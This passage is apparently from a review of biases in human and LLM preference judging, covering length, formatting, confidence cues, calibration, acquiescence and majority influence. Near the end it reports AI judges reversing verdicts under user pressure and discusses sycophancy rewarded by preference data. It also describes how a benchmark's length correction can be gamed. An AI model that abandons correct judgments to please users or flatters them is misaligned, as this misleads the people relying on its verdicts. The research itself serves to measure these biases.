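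Differences in the annotators and the analysis could explain why this result differs from PRIMEAPE's. Arena users are volunteers who can vote after a quick look, whereas PRIMEAPE's annotators were paid to read carefully and check facts. Maia Polo and colleagues also controlled for other features of the responses, such as creativity, while the PRIMEAPE figures are plain counts.

Random error in the judge's scores could also contribute to this effect, because the equation has no term for it. If the scores are a noisy measure of quality and longer answers are usually better, then length helps predict the human vote even after controlling for the judge's score. In the model, this would appear as people valuing length more than the judge does. Random error may not explain the whole effect, but it pushes the estimate in the reported direction.

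### Adding words without adding content

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effect of length more directly by varying it while keeping the content the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, then expanded its answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Five judges compared the two versions and could call a tie. For another 25 questions, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

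In this table, a positive score means the judge chose the longer version more often than the shorter one. A score of +44 means the judge chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often.

| Judge | Padded pairs, minimal prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step prompt | Full answer chosen over the cut one, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | 100% |
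| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | 100% |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer version even though it was supposed to add nothing. All five judges nearly always recognised the complete answer in the other test, so they could tell when extra length was useful. (A summary claim in the paper that all the judges prefer concise answers contradicts these figures.)

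Asking for step-by-step analysis did not reduce the preference for longer answers in any of the five judges, and it increased GPT-4o's by 30 points. This is another reason to doubt that judges favour longer answers because they do too little analysis.

The numbers are rough. Claude's apparent preference for shorter text amounts to a margin of six pairs out of 50. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's intended expansion was shorter than the source text, so the longer version was the original. An expansion that adds no new facts can also still help a reader by explaining something more clearly or giving an example.

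*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias. Among the 21 judges it tested on pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini had the highest score on its measure, at only 0.010. GPT-4o mini also had the largest gap in PRIMEAPE, where it favoured longer responses 11.3 points more often than people did. The same model can evidently look almost unbiased or strongly biased depending on the pairs and the measure. The paper warns against generalising beyond its single prompt and single definition of a length difference.

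There is less experimental evidence about people. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants decided whether chatbot answers of different lengths were correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 31% for a long one and 25% for a short one. An effort-saving account would predict the lower rate for long answers, but the rate for short answers was slightly lower still. Readers may have too little to check in a very short answer, and the mistake may be harder to find in a long one.

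These participants judged one answer at a time, so the result doesn't show which of two answers they would have preferred, or whether padding alone would have changed their choice.

### Markdown and plain prose

Evaluators can also see formatting without reading the answer. Chatbots often use markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik had AI judges compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and asked people to compare 30 of those pairs with the formatting displayed.

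People chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. Only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Llama chose the plain version only 3% of the time and neither version the rest of the time, so when it did pick one, it almost always picked markdown.

The human sample was two people, including Soumik. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 points for their combined rate of 57%. That margin accounts for the small number of verdicts but not for how much readers in general differ, which two people can't show. The human rate could easily be 70%, though it would have to be much higher to match Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

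A third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, each time with the highest confidence. Soumik had randomised which version came first, so this person appeared to choose markdown 14 times and prose 16 times. Soumik excluded these answers. Including them would have made the human preference for markdown look weaker and the gap with the judges larger.

The judges' preference for markdown does not depend on which response comes first. Across all 50 pairs, each judged in both orders, markdown won by 76 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 with Claude, 40 with Llama and 10 with GPT-4o. Maia Polo and colleagues similarly found, with a much larger human sample, that all six of their judges rewarded bold text more than Chatbot Arena users did.

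The preference for markdown varied by subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but had no overall preference for creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing by 45 points. Headings and lists probably make a worked solution easier to follow and a story worse, so some of these preferences may reflect good judgment. However, Claude never chose the plain version for mathematics, even where it might have read just as well.

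### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators who can't remove a length preference can try to correct for it afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

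This score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Telling it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

To correct for length, the researchers first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

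Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The $\tanh$ function levels off at 1, so going from 100 to 200 extra words matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts vary with length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.

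They then set the length term to zero, as if every answer were as long as the baseline's, and recalculate the win rate from the other two terms.

For example, suppose that half of a model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's and half are 500 words longer, and that all instructions are equally difficult. The standard deviation $s$ of the length differences is 200 words.

| | 100 words longer | 500 words longer |
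|---|---|---|
| $\Delta/s$ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $\tanh(\Delta/s)$ | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Observed win rate | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Log-odds of winning | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The ordinary win rate is the average of 54.0% and 66.5%, or 60.3%. The $\tanh$ value and the log-odds both rise by 0.53 between the two groups, so $\phi$ is 1. Subtracting the length effect from either group's log-odds gives $\theta=0.16-0.46=-0.30$. The length-controlled win rate is therefore $\sigma(-0.30)$, or 42.6%, so the model loses to the baseline once length is controlled for.

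On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A 2023 version of GPT-4 whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's rose 20 places in the ranking. The correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.07$).

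### What the correction assumes

The regression can't distinguish useful length from padding. In the worked example, the 500-word additions might have been in answers to questions that needed a fuller response. The judge would then have been right to prefer the longer answers, but the regression would still attribute those wins to length and remove them. The instruction term doesn't solve this because it describes how hard a question is, not how much detail the answer needs.

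The correction also relies on extrapolation. The figure of 42.6% is an estimate for answers as short as the baseline's, but the model in the example never wrote one that short. Dubois and colleagues show how a developer could exploit this. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left alone only those that were much better than the rest and close to the baseline in length. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised it to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which brought the figure down to 12.2%.

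Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the regression, but it can leave little data. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports this check for several medical models, each compared with the general model it was built from. The medical version of EuroLLM-22B won 59.0% of all its comparisons but only 45.5% of those with similar-length answers. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 questions had such answers, too few to support firm conclusions.

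### Correcting towards zero or towards people

Length control treats any effect of length as an error. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that a judge meant to reflect human preferences should instead favour length as much as people do, because removing a preference that people and judges share can push them further apart. On average in PRIMEAPE, for example, judges favoured longer responses 4.7 percentage points more often than people did. Correcting the judges to 50% would put them 10.2 points below people.

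But the human level of length bias is a poor target when developers are competing for a high score. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because they had found that people shared the bias. The preference was modest and did little harm on ordinary answers, but once the benchmark became a public ranking, developers could gain places by making their models write more.

It is also unclear whose level of preference for longer answers a judge should match. In PRIMEAPE, that level was 54% for English and 77% for Hindi. If annotators favour long answers because they skim, a judge corrected to match them will copy that shortcut. A developer who wants to predict what users will choose has good reason to match the judge to the preferences of similar users. A developer who wants to know which answer is better should try to stop padding from affecting the judge's verdict, while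 still letting the judge reward extra content. Length control doesn't quite do this, because it removes the effect of extra content along with that of padding.

A developer who chooses the human level also has to measure it without being misled by random errors. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends regressing the difference between the judge's score and the human score on length. In simulated data with a built-in length bias, this test detected the bias, which the usual reliability and agreement statistics had missed.

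*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias in choices between two answers as the judge's accuracy when humans preferred the longer answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a bias of 20 points. Random mistakes lower both accuracies equally, so they don't make a judge appear to favour short answers, as they can when developers compare how often the judge and the humans pick the longer answer. But the measure treats the human labels as correct, so a judge that reproduced all the annotators' length-driven mistakes would score zero.

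## Confident wording and the evaluator's own confidence

An evaluator can judge length and formatting at a glance, and tone after reading a few sentences. Neither requires checking the content, so an evaluator can mistake a confident response for a correct one. Developers sometimes also collect evaluators' confidence in their own judgments to decide which labels to trust. Confident wording and evaluator confidence need separate evidence, because confident wording might win more comparisons than it deserves even if evaluators who feel sure are usually right.

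### Errors that assertive wording hides

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the tone of responses from five language models. One instruction was to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. The prompts were requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. The error rates exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

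| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors about a tenth as often as the researchers in these responses, and a little more than half as often in cautious ones.

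The reported percentages match samples of only 48, 59 and 57 responses. With so few, the difference between the 22-point shortfall for authoritative responses and the 16-point shortfall for responses with no instruction could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between authoritative responses and cautious ones, which had a 5-point shortfall.

Individual workers may also have noticed more errors than the table shows. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers took the most common of four workers' verdicts and counted a tie as half an error. If they did the same here, an error that each worker had a 20% chance of spotting would be counted only about 10% of the time.

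### Why factual errors barely lower the overall score

In that earlier experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 responses, and another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text in the prompt lowered it much less.

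Some of this may be a statistical effect, because workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks make errors look less important than they are. But an error that nobody notices can't lower a rating, so the result is much the same for the person using the labels.

A hurried evaluator can easily skip checking facts. Unlike a refusal, a false date isn't obvious on reading, because it looks just like a true one. To find it, the evaluator has to pick out a claim, leave the page, search, and then do the same for the next claim. Even by the researchers' count, at least three quarters of the responses contained no factual error, so a worker who assumed there were none and never checked would usually be right. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" gives the worker a reason to check.

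Workers spent little time on each pair of responses. Those who looked for errors earned £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so half of them took less than about 2 minutes 45 seconds. In the experiment on tone, they had to read a prompt and two responses, look for seven kinds of error, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google in that time. Workers who gave only overall ratings earned £0.30 per pair, which at that rate allows less than 85 seconds, and their instructions did not mention checking facts.

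Workers also missed most of the cases in which an authoritative response misrepresented its prompt (they reported 2.6%, the researchers 19.3%). They could have caught these by rereading the text on their screen, so the lack of a web search doesn't fully explain what they missed.

Workers seem to have judged factual accuracy by their general impression of a response instead of checking its claims. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a model's response to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatched prompt didn't make their claims any less true. An assertive tone could plausibly have the opposite effect, creating a good impression that leads workers to miss real errors.

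It is less clear whether assertive wording also makes raters prefer a response. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the form had asked workers how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good response is likely to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also changed the content of responses, raising the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin, so a rater who marked this answer down was reacting to more than its tone.

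### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a benchmark for which GPT-4o added phrases such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers without otherwise changing them. In one task, judges marked an answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In the other, they chose between a correct and an incorrect response, seeing each pair in both orders.

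| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain (%) | With a claim of certainty (%) | Hedged (%) | Correct response chosen over a plain wrong one: plain (%) | Hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

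(The first three columns of figures cover answers written by GPT-4.)

All five judges chose the correct response less often when it was hedged and the wrong one was plain. Adding claims of certainty didn't help either. Most judges slightly preferred the plain version, possibly because the additions were clumsy, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". These additions also differed from the assertive responses in Hosking's experiment, which sounded sure throughout.

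Nine people did the first task on 100 of the same questions, three for each version of the answers. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain answers and answers that claimed certainty, and 87.0% on hedged ones. Across all the answers in that task, correct and incorrect, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers were hedged. This is the most direct evidence that AI judges penalise hedging more than people do.

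This result comes from an easy task, however. People could see the reference answer, so they could check each answer against it and ignore the tone. Hosking's workers had no reference answer, and tone made a large difference to their judgments. Some of the added phrases also do more than hedge, so a strict judge has some reason to reject an answer that contains "I don't know" or "seems unlikely", even if the right name follows.

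Newer tests show the same bias against hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave job interview answers an average score of 3.28 when the wording was confident and 2.61 when it was hedged. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges favour an authoritative tone, and more strongly when they compare two responses than when they rate one alone.

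Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a correct answer is more useful to a reader when it is stated plainly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say that a good evaluator should rank plain correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and plain wrong ones last. The five reward models they tested preferred plain correct answers to hedged correct ones, but all five also preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Reward models learn from preference labels, so they may have learned to penalize hedging from evaluators who disliked it, or from data in which the hedged answers really were worse.

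Misreading doesn't seem to explain why AI judges penalise hedging. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a group of language models rated how confident statements sounded, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. Models and people may instead differ in how much weight they give to how confident a response sounds. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes one pair of responses that 21 language models and seven people judged. They largely agreed about the qualities of each response. All those who saw a difference in persuasiveness found Response A more persuasive, and all those who saw a difference in directness found Response B more direct. But the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. This example only illustrates the possibility, because it involves a single pair and a human majority of one.

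### Experts, famous names and citations

A judge can also favor a response because of its supposed source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled responses by source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first response 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown" than when the labels were swapped. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their written rationales, so a developer who read the rationales would not have discovered the effect.

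Citations can instead make a judge less likely to choose a response. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added invented references to responses, such as a page in a nonexistent textbook. They tested seven ordinary AI judges and eight typed decision models, most of which are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The typical decision model chose the better response 66% of the time without a citation. This rose to 81% when the worse response had a fake citation and fell to 41% when the better response had one.

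These models avoided the citation, whereas earlier judges tended to trust one. On a benchmark that puts fake citations only on worse responses, this avoidance would look like good judgment. The five ordinary judges from 2026 were about as sensitive as these models to a citation on the better response. The claim that a famous model had written the worse response swayed three of the decision models but had no clear effect on any of the five ordinary judges.

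The judges may be right to distrust an invented source, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test real citations to find out whether the judges distrust those too. Because they tested only AI judges and Hosking and colleagues tested only people, a fair comparison would show both groups the same confident, hedged and cited versions of an answer, without a reference answer.

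### Calibration

An evaluator is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

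| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points | 0.6 × 15 = 9 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 points |

The ECE is 11 points, and the judge is overconfident at both levels. Its confidence is still useful, because its high-confidence verdicts are right much more often than the others. Another judge might be right on 70 of the 100 pairs and report 70% confidence every time. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which verdicts to check.

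Calibration also requires a standard of correctness, which preference labels often lack. The right level of confidence depends on what the judge is predicting. If 70% of annotators prefer Response A, a well-calibrated judge should be 70% confident in A when predicting the verdict of one random annotator, but nearly certain when predicting the majority verdict.

A developer can gauge a model's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the probability it gave to the letter A or B, or asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer stays the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on its probabilities and badly calibrated on the confidence it states, or the reverse.

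### People and a judge rating their confidence on the same stories

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked human annotators and GPT-5 to compare stories and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each of 100 items had a reference story and two candidates, and the evaluator chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each item, as did GPT-5. The two people agreed on 86% of items, and GPT-5 agreed with a person 81% of the time on average.

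| GPT-5's confidence | The person's confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 94.6% |
| 5 | Lowest level reported | 66.7% |
| 4 | 4–5 | About chance |
| 4 | 2–3 | Moderate |
| 2–3 | Any | About chance |

(The paper gives the lowest human level as 1 but also states that nobody chose 1.)

GPT-5 gave a confidence of 5 on 69 items and agreed with people on 92.8% of them. Its overall agreement rate of 81% implies that it agreed with them on only about 55% of the other 31. In practice, its five-point scale worked as a two-level signal, with 5 meaning that it probably matched people and anything lower meaning that its agreement was little better than chance.

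The person's confidence added information when GPT-5 was sure. When GPT-5 gave a 4, people who felt sure agreed with it less often than people who didn't, but with so few items this may be due to chance.

In this study, "confidence" meant how large the difference was between two stories in their similarity to a reference, which is close to the strength of a preference. People were instructed to give 4 or 5 when one story was clearly more similar, and GPT-5's prompt was much the same. A developer who keeps only the verdicts with a 5 will therefore keep the easy items, as Thennal D K and Hatzel acknowledge. People also agreed unusually well on similarity of plot, which is a narrower question than quality.

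A person's stated confidence means little if they haven't done the task. For example, one volunteer in Soumik's formatting test always chose "Response 1" with the highest confidence.

### How far to trust a confident judge

On harder questions, AI judges have been badly overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs in which one response was correct and the other subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of pairs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3%, with an ECE of 18 points, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4%, with an ECE of 12. GPT-4o's ECE was higher when confidence was measured in other ways, at 45 points using the probability of its answer and 47 using ten repeated runs.

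The scoring probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. One model was right on only 20% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test must have counted something besides a wrong choice as an error, perhaps a tie or a verdict that changed when the responses were swapped. A model's confidence in a single choice would look too high against that stricter standard. The test also measured correctness, so it can't show whether the models' confidence predicts what people prefer.

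Lukassen and colleagues come closer to that with pairs from preference datasets, where "correct" meant choosing the response the dataset had marked as preferred. The ECE of the eight decision models ranged from 7 to 25 points. The worst, Solar Decide, was 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time. Poor calibration can also mean underconfidence. On a set of easier pairs, the model Kev 4B was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 20 points. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, Kev must have been heavily underconfident.

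The decision models' probabilities predicted fairly well which verdicts would stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the responses or adding padding. Across most of the tests, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could use these probabilities to send uncertain verdicts to a second judge.

But that safeguard fails for some of the cues in this section. Adding a fake citation to the better response overturned even confident verdicts, and so did rewriting a response in an emotional tone. The better-calibrated models were no less biased. Nobody has run the same test on people, so we don't know whether a fake citation would also change verdicts that annotators feel sure of.

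## Agreeing with a suggestion

Acquiescence is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with statements more often than their opinions warrant. The psychologist Douglas Jackson gave the same people a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a version in which every statement meant the opposite. He found a high positive correlation between agreement with the two versions, although people who agreed with one should have disagreed with the other.

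Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. Suppose a tenth of respondents agree with everything and 60% of the others support a policy. Then 64% of respondents will agree that the policy is good, and 46% will agree that it is bad. Sincere answers would add up to 100%, but these add up to 110%. The difference is a simple measure of acquiescence:

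$$\text{excess agreement}=P(\text{yes to a statement})+P(\text{yes to its opposite})-1$$

A negative value means that people say no to both more often than they say yes to both.

There are three main explanations for why people agree with suggestions. People may treat a survey as a conversation, in which it is polite to agree, especially with an interviewer of higher status. They may satisfice, looking for reasons to accept a statement and stopping before they reach the reasons against it. Or some people may have more agreeable personalities. Low-status respondents agreed more often in some studies, which fits the politeness explanation, but several other studies did not find this. Roberts and colleagues' review showed that support for the satisficing explanation is also mixed.

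Annotators choosing between two responses have no statement to agree with unless the question suggests an answer. If a tenth of annotators always say yes to "Is Response 1 better than Response 2?", Response 1 will win 55% of comparisons against an equally good response. Developers also ask yes/no questions about a single response, such as whether it meets a requirement. A bias towards "yes" mostly cancels out when they compare two models' pass rates, but when a "yes" is enough to add a response to a training set, the bias lets in responses that don't meet the requirement.

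### Yes and no from language models

Braun tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on classification questions, mostly about legal texts. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the model agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. When Braun replaced the neutral English questions with plain yes/no questions, the models rejected the proposed answer 31% to 203% more often.

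Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whatever it means. However, the evidence for this comes from the "disagree" question, where the comparison is mismatched. Saying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of neutral answers that meant "void". All five models actually said "no" to this question less often than their neutral answers implied. Braun's English counts give these results:

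| Model | "Yes" when asked if it agrees (%) | "Yes" when asked if it disagrees (%) | Excess agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | −2 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

Four of the five models showed what survey researchers would call acquiescence. By the same measure, all five leaned towards "yes" in Polish, while the German results were mixed. Braun tested only one wording of each question, and "Do you disagree that...?" is awkward enough to cause some errors.

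Newer models can lean strongly towards "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an excess agreement of −91 points, so it nearly always said no to both. Huang varied the order of "yes" and "no" and attributed 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to its position. Turning reasoning on moved the total 70 points closer to zero.

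GPT-5.6-Luna, another of the models, seemed almost unbiased at −8 points when it answered "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with the letters A and B, and balanced which letter came first and which one meant "yes", the model favored the affirmative verdict by 42 points.

Some apparent agreement comes from how a model reads the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect that...?" and 84.5% of those beginning "Is it not correct that...?". The benchmark treats the two forms as equivalent, and 22 of its 29 models said "yes" more often to the second. But people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to ask for confirmation, so "yes" means the claim is correct. Sonnet's accuracy on these questions was 17.5%, far below chance, which suggests that it usually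 read them this way.

Uncertainty may also affect people and models differently. Survey respondents tend to agree when in doubt, but *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to say "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. Step-by-step reasoning generally made this worse, though it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Huang's test.

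The questions in these studies were about contracts, morals, logic and facts, so we can't use the results to predict which way an AI judge will lean when checking whether a response is helpful. A developer can find out by asking the judge about each requirement and its opposite.

### Labels filled in beforehand

Some annotation forms show a suggested label, which the annotator can accept or correct. This saves time when the suggestion is right, but when it is wrong, accepting it is easier than correcting it.

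Beck found that annotators corrected fewer suggested labels when they also had to supply the right value. This supports the effort explanation. Politeness towards the AI or trust in it would not explain the difference, because only the work needed to make a correction changed.

A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of the suggested labels are wrong. An annotator who catches every error accepts 90% of the suggestions, and one who checks nothing accepts 100%. An annotator who catches 40% of the errors accepts 96%, leaving 6% of the labels wrong. To tell these annotators apart, a developer needs to include some suggestions that are known to be wrong and count how many each annotator corrects.

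A suggestion can also influence an annotator who does check it, because people tend to keep their judgments close to a value they have just seen. This is called anchoring. Suppose an annotator would score a pair −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, slightly favouring Response 1, but the form suggests +3. If the annotator gives the suggestion 30% of the weight, the final score is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2, and Response 2 wins. An annotator who would have given −3 would still favour Response 1, at −1.2. Anchoring is therefore most likely to change the winner when the annotator's own preference is weak.

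### What other people chose

Koo and colleagues tested whether evaluators would follow a majority. They added an invented statistic to the instructions, such as "85% of people believe this response is better." The Mechanical Turk workers followed the statistic in 47% of cases, and the early chatbot Vicuna did so in 81%.

Other models from 2023 and early 2024 varied widely. ChatGPT followed the majority 86% of the time, Mistral 54% and GPT-4 never. Llama 2 followed the majority 4% of the time, but it often failed to return a usable verdict, so its low score isn't good evidence of independence. These models are now obsolete, so the results can't show how a current judge would respond.

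Koo and colleagues compare all of these rates with random guessing (25%), which is as misleading here as in their order test. If the statistic named the same response both times, an unbiased evaluator with firm preferences would choose that response for about half the pairs, and the human rate of 47% would be no evidence of influence. If the statistic switched to the other response when the order changed, that evaluator would never choose the named response both times, and 47% would be a large effect. GPT-4's score of zero is easier to explain in the second case, because in the first GPT-4 would have to reject the majority's choice every time.

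Following a majority can be reasonable, since 85% of readers preferring a response is evidence that it is better. But a label copied from other people gives the developer no new information.

### Pressure from a user

Wu also tested what AI judges do when someone disagrees with them. After a model had explained its choice, the user correctly stated which response it had chosen, called the other one "much better" and told the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had also misstated their choices.)

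Wu interprets this result as compliance. Forgetting can't explain it, because most of the models corrected the mistake when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them.

Changing a verdict to match the user's isn't always a mistake, though. Many of Wu's pairs were probably close, and a judge has some reason to change a close verdict when a user disagrees. But a judge that weighed the evidence should give way much more often when the user is right. If the user was right on half of the pairs and the median model always gave way on those, its overall rate of 91.4% means it also gave way on about 83% of the pairs where the user was wrong.

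An AI judge may reverse its verdict, whether or not it was correct, when a developer questions a surprising result in the same conversation. The risk is lower in ordinary use, where nobody argues with the verdict. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so the study can't show whether annotators would have kept their labels. An annotator might well change a label too if a manager said the other response was much better.

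### Compliance and acquiescence

Whether giving way to a user is the same as acquiescence depends partly on why people acquiesce. If they do it out of politeness, the two are closely related. A respondent may assume that the interviewer believes the statement in the question, and a user who says "I think the other response is much better" is just stating such a belief openly.

If people acquiesce to save effort, their acquiescence has less in common with the behavior of Wu's models. A respondent can agree with a statement without thinking about it. Wu's models had already compared the responses and explained their choice, so keeping it would have taken no more work than defending the other response.

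The evidence from models also suggests that a tendency to say yes is separate from a tendency to defer to the user. A model that agreed with any statement would have accepted Wu's false claims about its own choice, but most of the models almost never did. GPT-5.6-Luna preferred the affirmative verdict even when no user had expressed an opinion, and Huang warns against calling this deference to the user. Developers should therefore test for the two tendencies separately, because a judge that gives balanced answers to yes/no questions may still abandon a correct verdict when challenged.

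### Responses that agree with the user

The responses being compared can also differ in whether they agree with the user. If a user says that lightning never strikes the same place twice, one response might agree while the other corrects the mistake. Annotators or AI judges that choose the response that agrees reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when they are wrong.

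Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for responses that agree with the user in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

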